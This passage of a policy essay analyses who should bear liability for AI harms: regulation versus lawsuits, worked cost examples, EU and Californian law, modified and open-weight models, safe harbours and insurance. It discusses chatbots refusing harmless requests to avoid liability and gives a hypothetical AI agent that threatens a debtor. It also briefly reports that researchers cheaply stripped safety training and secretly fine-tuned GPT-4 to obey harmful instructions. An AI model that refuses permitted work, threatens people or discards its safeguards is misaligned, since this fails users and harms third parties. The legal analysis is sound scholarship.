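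- Regulation also has the advantage if companies are likely to escape lawsuits, because the harm is spread thinly, takes years to appear or is hard to trace.
- Liability is usually cheaper to administer, because courts deal only with cases in which somebody claims to have suffered harm, while a regulator has to supervise careful companies too.

Sarel applied these tests in *Restraining ChatGPT* (2023). He thought AI companies understood their own precautions better than any regulator, could usually pay for moderate harm, and would be expensive to regulate because they can move their servers abroad. The risk that they would escape lawsuits, however, favoured regulation. A company keeps changing its chatbot, so the chatbot may answer correctly by the time of a trial, and the victim has to reconstruct what an older version did. Sarel concluded that the tests favour liability, provided that the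 law makes lawsuits a credible threat.

His main example was a lawyer who relies on ChatGPT's wrong answer about stolen goods and harms a client. The tests give different results for other harms. If a chatbot tells a café owner that the classmate is a convicted thief, the classmate may never find out, so the company will probably escape a lawsuit. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, no company could pay for the damage. The student who makes fake nudes usually can't pay either, and a regulator needs little technical knowledge to see that an image editor shouldn't undress strangers. Both points support the EU's safeguard duty for such images. Shavell thought liability suited ordinary accidents and that serious hazards to health or the environment needed direct regulation.

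The case for frontier laws relies on the fact that only developers see their own test results. This is compatible with the knowledge test because a disclosure rule leaves developers free to choose their precautions, so the regulator doesn't need to know more than they do. Disclosure also makes liability work better, because victims can use the disclosed information as evidence.

### An example with three precautions

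A legislature that chooses liability must also decide who should be liable. Economists usually recommend the "least-cost avoider", meaning whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. This rule is simple to apply if only one precaution is worth taking, but with AI there may be several.

Suppose a deployer rents a developer's model and sells employers a tool that writes background reports on job applicants. Some reports contain invented convictions, and the expected harm to applicants is $10 per report. The developer can add a filter that costs $1 per report and removes 60% of the expected harm. The deployer can check reports against court records for $1.50 per report, which halves whatever harm remains. The employer, who is the user, can spend $6 worth of time per report on phone calls, which also halves whatever harm remains.

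| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Developer's filter | $1 | $4 | $5 |
| Deployer's check | $1.50 | $5 | $6.50 |
| User's check | $6 | $5 | $11 |
| Filter and deployer's check | $2.50 | $2 | $4.50 |
| All three | $8.50 | $1 | $9.50 |

The best result is for the developer and the deployer to act and for the employer to rely on them:

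$$\$1+\$1.50+(\$10\times0.4\times0.5)=\$4.50.$$

If only the employer is liable, it pays the damages rather than checking, because checking would cost $6 and save $5. The total cost stays at $10. If only the developer is liable, it adds the filter, because spending $1 saves it $6. The total cost is then $5 if the deployer does nothing.

A legislature could not get both companies to act here by dividing the damages between them in fixed shares, because the shares needed add up to more than 100%. Once the filter is in place, the deployer's $1.50 check prevents $2 of harm, so it is worth buying only if the deployer bears at least 75% of the damages. Once the check is in place, the developer's $1 filter prevents $3 of harm, so the developer must bear at least a third for the filter to be worth buying.

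A negligence rule avoids this problem by making each company fully liable if it skips its own reasonable precaution. A developer that left out the filter would owe $5 per report to save $1, and a deployer that left out the check would owe $4 to save $1.50. Both therefore take their precautions, and the total falls to $4.50. However, the court has to know which precautions are worth their cost, and applicants receive nothing for the remaining $2 of harm.

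The employer in this example is careless at worst, whereas the student intended harm and could have prevented it at no cost by not posting the picture. By the least-cost test, the student should always pay. But the threat of liability won't stop someone who expects to remain anonymous or has no money, so it makes sense to hold the student responsible and also require the company to take cheap precautions.

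### Contracts and unpaid judgments

The two companies can also reach the best result by contract. If only the developer is liable, it still owes $4 per report after adding the filter, so it would gain by paying the deployer up to $2 for a check that costs $1.50. If only the deployer is liable, it would pay up to $3 for a filter that costs the developer $1. As the economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960, parties who can bargain without much time or expense may reach the efficient result whichever of them the law makes liable.

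The job applicant can't bargain with anyone, because she may not know the report exists. Economists call harm to outsiders like her an externality, and Sarel considers it the main economic reason for liability. He is less concerned about harm to users, because they have a contract with the company. But that contract protects users of a consumer chatbot less than he assumes, because hardly anybody reads the terms and nobody can negotiate them.

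Contracts can also move the cost to the wrong party. Sarel notes that in June 2023, OpenAI's terms disclaimed liability and required users to cover the company's losses if somebody else brought a claim. In the example, a clause like that would put the cost back on the employer, even though the employer's check isn't worth making. Courts don't always enforce such terms against consumers, but a small business might have to pay.

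Unpaid judgments are a more serious problem. Suppose the expected harm of $10 comes from one report in 100,000 that ruins a career and causes a loss of $1 million. Only the deployer is liable, and it can lose no more than its $100,000 in assets, so its expected cost is $1 per report. A check costs $1.50 and would save it 50 cents, so it doesn't check. It won't pay $1 for the filter either, because the filter would save it only 60 cents. The total goes back to $10, and a victim recovers a tenth of her loss.

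One solution is to make the developer liable for whatever the deployer can't pay, which would be $9 of the expected $10. The developer would then add the filter, which would save it $5.40. It would also have a reason to pay for the deployer's check, or refuse to rent its model to firms that don't make one, because the check would save it a further $1.80. The economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier reached a similar conclusion in 2005 about manufacturers of ordinary products whose customers injure others and can't pay. But this liability could make developers unwilling to rent models to small firms.

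### When users can check the answer

Checking is too expensive for the employer in the example, but a lawyer or a doctor may be able to do it cheaply. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) modeled this case mathematically in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, a University of Barcelona working paper. A professional has to choose between a safe course and a risky one that may hurt other people, and can ask an AI for a recommendation. The answer is correct if the AI is reliable on that occasion, and otherwise no better than a coin toss. The professional can pay for a check that catches some of the unreliable answers. The developer can spend money to make the AI reliable more often, but nobody else can see how much it spends.

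Under these assumptions, making the professional liable leads to the right amount of checking, because the person who decides whether to check also pays for mistakes. But it gives the developer no reason to invest in improvements, because customers can't see them and so won't pay more for them. Making the developer liable encourages investment but can make the professional careless.

A numerical example from De Chiara and colleagues shows when each rule works better. If its figures are read as thousands of dollars, the risky course earns $4,000 but has a 30% chance of causing $20,000 of harm to others and $4,000 of damage to the professional's reputation. A check costs $200 and catches 80% of unreliable answers. Under their formulas, a liable professional would ignore an AI that was reliable less than about 14% of the time, check one that was reliable 14% to 89% of the time, and trust a more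 reliable one without checking. If the developer were liable instead, the professional would never check.

With the same numbers, making the professional liable is better if the technology is less than about 65% reliable before the developer invests in improving it. Above that level, making the developer liable is better, because further improvement is worth more than checking. The 65% figure depends on the invented numbers, but De Chiara and colleagues prove that the switch happens more generally. This suggests that legislators should place more liability on developers as models improve.

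The conclusion depends on investment being hidden. If customers could see how accurate each AI was, liable professionals would pay more for a better one, and their liability alone would produce the best result. Independent tests like those of Artificial Analysis therefore help liability work. But a law firm would need to know how often a model invents court cases, which a general score doesn't show.

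In the model, the developer may invest less when professionals get better at catching mistakes, because it expects to pay for fewer of them. Developer liability can also make professionals too cautious. A doctor who cares about her reputation may expect that she won't bother to check the AI's answers, and so decide not to use it even when using it and checking its answers would be worthwhile.

De Chiara and colleagues also examine a compromise in which the professional pays unless she checked the answer, in which case the developer pays. This encourages checking, sometimes too much, since some professionals will check only to pass the liability to the developer. If the AI is so accurate that nobody bothers to check, the developer never pays and stops investing. A court would also have to decide whether the professional really checked the answer or just ticked a box.

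Sarel considers a simpler rule, comparative negligence, for users who are harmed themselves. If a user loses $1,000 but could have reduced the loss to $800 by spending $50 to check the answer, the company owes only $800. This gives users a reason to check and still makes the company pay for harm they couldn't reasonably prevent. Neither compromise applies to the classmate, who had no answer to check.

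Companies sometimes accept liability voluntarily. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if copyright owners sued them over the output of its AI software. De Chiara and colleagues point out that such a promise can attract customers and commit the company to preventing infringement, because it will have to pay if it fails. Customers can demand similar promises about other errors, but people who have no contract with the company can't.

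### What legislators have enacted

The EU's new directive on defective products puts most of the responsibility on the manufacturer. National governments have until 9 December 2026 to write it into their own law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) adds that the directive applies only to products placed on the market after that date, so people whom Grok undressed in images in January can't rely on it.

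Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product whether a customer downloads it or uses it online, and an AI provider counts as a manufacturer. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and, in some technically complex cases, can presume a defect.

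The directive helps much less with the harms that chatbots usually cause. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the destruction of data, with some exceptions for property and data that people use for work. A breach of privacy, discrimination or pure economic loss (lost money without any injury or damage to property) is not enough by itself for a claim. If the classmate loses a job because of an invented conviction, her loss is purely economic, and a fake nude is mainly a breach of her privacy. She could claim under the directive only if she also suffered something like clinical depression. Companies can't claim, so the publishers who won in Munich could not have used it.

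Even with a medical diagnosis, the classmate might lose because the directive's recitals exclude "information" from the definition of a product, giving the contents of e-books and media files as examples. An AI company will probably argue that a false answer is information too. The classmate could reply that her complaint is about the software that generated the false conviction, and that an e-book doesn't generate anything after publication. Her argument is better, but a court could accept either one.

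A second EU proposal would have covered some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people with claims under national law, which usually require proof of fault. Sarel describes two presumptions that a company could have rebutted. If the company disobeyed a court order to disclose evidence, the court would have presumed it was at fault. Under certain conditions, the court would also have presumed the fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

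Sarel objected, fairly, that the proposal would in practice have treated companies with high-risk systems more strictly without considering whether the user could have prevented the harm. But its withdrawal hurts victims most in the cases that the product rules exclude. Those victims must now prove fault and causation under whichever of the 27 national laws applies, often against a company that holds all the records.

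California took a narrower step with AB 316, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Without this rule, everyone involved could blame the software, which can't pay damages. A firm whose AI agent threatens a debtor, for example, can't argue that the agent acted by itself. But it can still argue that it was careful, that nobody could have foreseen the threat, or that the developer was more at fault, and the courts decide how to divide the damages.

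### Modified and open-weight models

AB 316 is right to mention people who modify AI, because many products rely on a model that one company trained and another changed. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) studies these modifiers, who range from individuals to multinationals. Some train a model further on a smaller set of data (often called fine-tuning), while others connect it to new tools or build software around it. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for adapting and using OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year.

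Fine-tuning a model typically cost less than 1% of the original training in research cited by Williams and colleagues, and most of the modifications studied improved test results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Other researchers removed safety training at low cost, and one group used OpenAI's own interface to secretly train GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions. There were surprisingly few verified cases of modified models causing harm in early 2025, perhaps because it is rarely clear from news reports about misuse whether someone had altered the model.

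Both the original developer and the modifier lack some of the information they need. A modifier knows what it will use the model for but, like the hospital mentioned earlier, may accidentally weaken the model's refusals. The developer knows how it trained the model but can't foresee every modification. Williams and colleagues compare three responses: duties on modifiers, duties on original developers to guard against dangerous modifications, and reliance on negligence law and voluntary guidance.

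Duties on those who modify a model would target the people who made the dangerous change, but a regulator would have to supervise thousands of small firms. Duties on original developers would be easier to enforce. A developer of a hosted model could vet customers, limit further training and cut off those who remove safeguards. But it might also respond to such duties by forbidding useful modifications or monitoring all its customers closely. Most of these measures would be impractical for an open-weight model.

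Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance for everyone and duties on the original developers, and would regulate modifiers only if harm continued. They suggest that duties on a modifier should then depend on three questions:

1. Is the original model itself subject to regulation?
2. If so, did the modifier knowingly change its safeguards in a significant way?
3. If not, did the modifier have some other reason to think that the change could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer?

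A modifier who met the first condition and either of the others would have to register with the authorities, then show that the risk was still acceptable or that new safeguards had reduced it.

This plan makes sense for the most powerful models because it would leave most small firms alone. But it would do little for the classmate. Frontier laws don't cover small image generators, so anyone who turns one into a nudify app would pass the first question. For everyday harms, a simpler principle is enough. Whoever removes a safeguard or adapts a model for a harmful purpose should be responsible for the result. The EU's product rules partly do this already, by treating anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control as its manufacturer.

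The original developer should still be responsible for what it could reasonably have done before release, though this may not be much. In the earlier example, suppose the developer releases the model's weights, and the people who cause nine-tenths of the harm would remove the filter. The filter can then affect only $1 of the expected $10 of harm. It prevents 60 cents of harm and costs $1, so it is no longer worth adding, and a court should not require it. The developer should instead consider safeguards that are harder to remove, such as careful selection of the training data.

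The European Union also exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for the defects and the volunteers who wrote the software are not. This protects hobbyists and gives the victim someone who can probably pay. The exemption doesn't apply if the supplier charges for the software or, in most cases, takes users' personal data in exchange. Courts may find it harder to classify a large company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services. Many open-weight licences restrict how people can use or share the model, so it may not count as free and open-source software.

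If the student alters the model and runs it on a laptop, no deployer is involved and the developer may have taken every reasonable precaution. The classmate can then sue only the student, so may never receive full compensation. Supporters of open release should weigh this drawback against the benefits to researchers and small firms.

### Negligence, strict liability, safe harbours and insurance

Legislators must also decide how demanding liability should be. A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it follows stated practices. Legislators can combine insurance with any of the other rules.

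| Rule | Care | Over-refusal | Small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Good, if courts can identify the worthwhile precautions | Some, because a vague standard encourages companies to do too much | A careful firm owes no damages but may still face a costly trial |
| Strict liability | Strong, even for precautions that a court would overlook | High where a company earns little from harmless answers | One large judgment can close a careful firm |
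| Safe harbour | Good up to the listed practices, weak beyond them | Low, unless companies can qualify by refusing everything | A clear target, if the practices are affordable |
| Compulsory insurance | Good only if the insurer can check the precautions | Depends on what the insurer charges or demands | Victims get paid, but new firms may struggle to get cover |

Negligence and strict liability often lead to the same precautions. In one of Sarel's examples, an extra hour of reviewing code costs $100 and reduces the chance of a $20,000 loss from 10% to 9%, which lowers expected harm by $200. A company will do the review under strict liability, where it has to pay for all harm, and also under negligence, where it has to pay only if it was careless.

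Negligence and strict liability differ more in how much of an activity they encourage. Sarel imagines a company that could launch a second product, which would earn $1,000 and cause $2,000 of expected harm even after the company spends $100 on precautions. Under negligence, the company isn't liable if it takes those precautions, so it launches the product and keeps $900, although society loses $1,100 overall. Under strict liability, it doesn't launch because it would have to pay for the harm.

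This argument for strict liability assumes that the company's revenue reflects the product's full value, which is plausible for the background reports. With both precautions, each report costs society $4.50, and under strict liability the price would have to cover that amount. Employers who value a report at less than $4.50 would stop buying, as they should. The owner of a free chatbot can't raise its price, so it may have the chatbot refuse to answer instead, like the company in the earlier example that earned a cent per answer. Strict liability therefore suits paid tools with a narrow purpose much better than free general-purpose chatbots.

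Strict liability also gives a company more reason to investigate risks that nobody understands yet, because it will pay for the resulting harm whether or not it knew of the risk. Negligence can discourage such investigation if courts consider only what the company knew, much as a duty to warn can discourage a company from reviewing its users' conversations. Courts can avoid this by asking what reasonable testing would have revealed.

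A safe harbour helps a small developer by letting it know in advance which precautions are enough. But Sarel recounts Shavell's warning that companies will do only the minimum if compliance protects them from liability. In the background-report example, if the filter alone were enough to protect both companies, the deployer would drop its check and the total cost would rise from $4.50 to $5. A safe harbour that required all three precautions would raise the total to $9.50, almost as much as taking no precautions.

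Relying on the list alone is therefore risky. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1983) found that using regulation and liability together is generally better than using either alone. The regulator can then set a modest minimum, and liability gives riskier companies a reason to do more. A safe harbour could work similarly if following the listed practices created only a presumption of reasonable care, which a victim could rebut by showing, for instance, that the company had ignored a specific complaint. The practices should also include testing how often the product refuses harmless requests, or companies could earn their protection by refusing nearly everything.

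Compulsory insurance can solve the problem of a deployer that has only $100,000. If the developer has added its filter, full cover would cost the deployer about $4 per report, or $2 if it does its check, ignoring the insurer's own costs. The deployer wouldn't buy either policy voluntarily, because its expected loss is only 40 cents per report. If the law required cover, the deployer would spend $1.50 on the check to save $2 on the premium. Victims would be paid in full, and the total cost would again be $4.50 per report.

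This works only if the insurer can verify that the deployer makes the check. Otherwise it has to charge careful and careless firms the same, and the deployer has no reason to check. AI also makes losses harder to spread. Thousands of deployers may rent the same model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once, whereas house fires mostly happen independently. Insurers may respond by excluding AI or charging more than a new firm can afford.

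Compulsory insurance would therefore make most sense for firms that sell AI tools for serious uses, such as hiring or medical advice, with the developer liable for losses above the policy's limit. It would be excessive for a hobbyist who shares a modified model. It also wouldn't help the classmate recover damages from the student, because liability policies normally exclude harm the policyholder causes on purpose.
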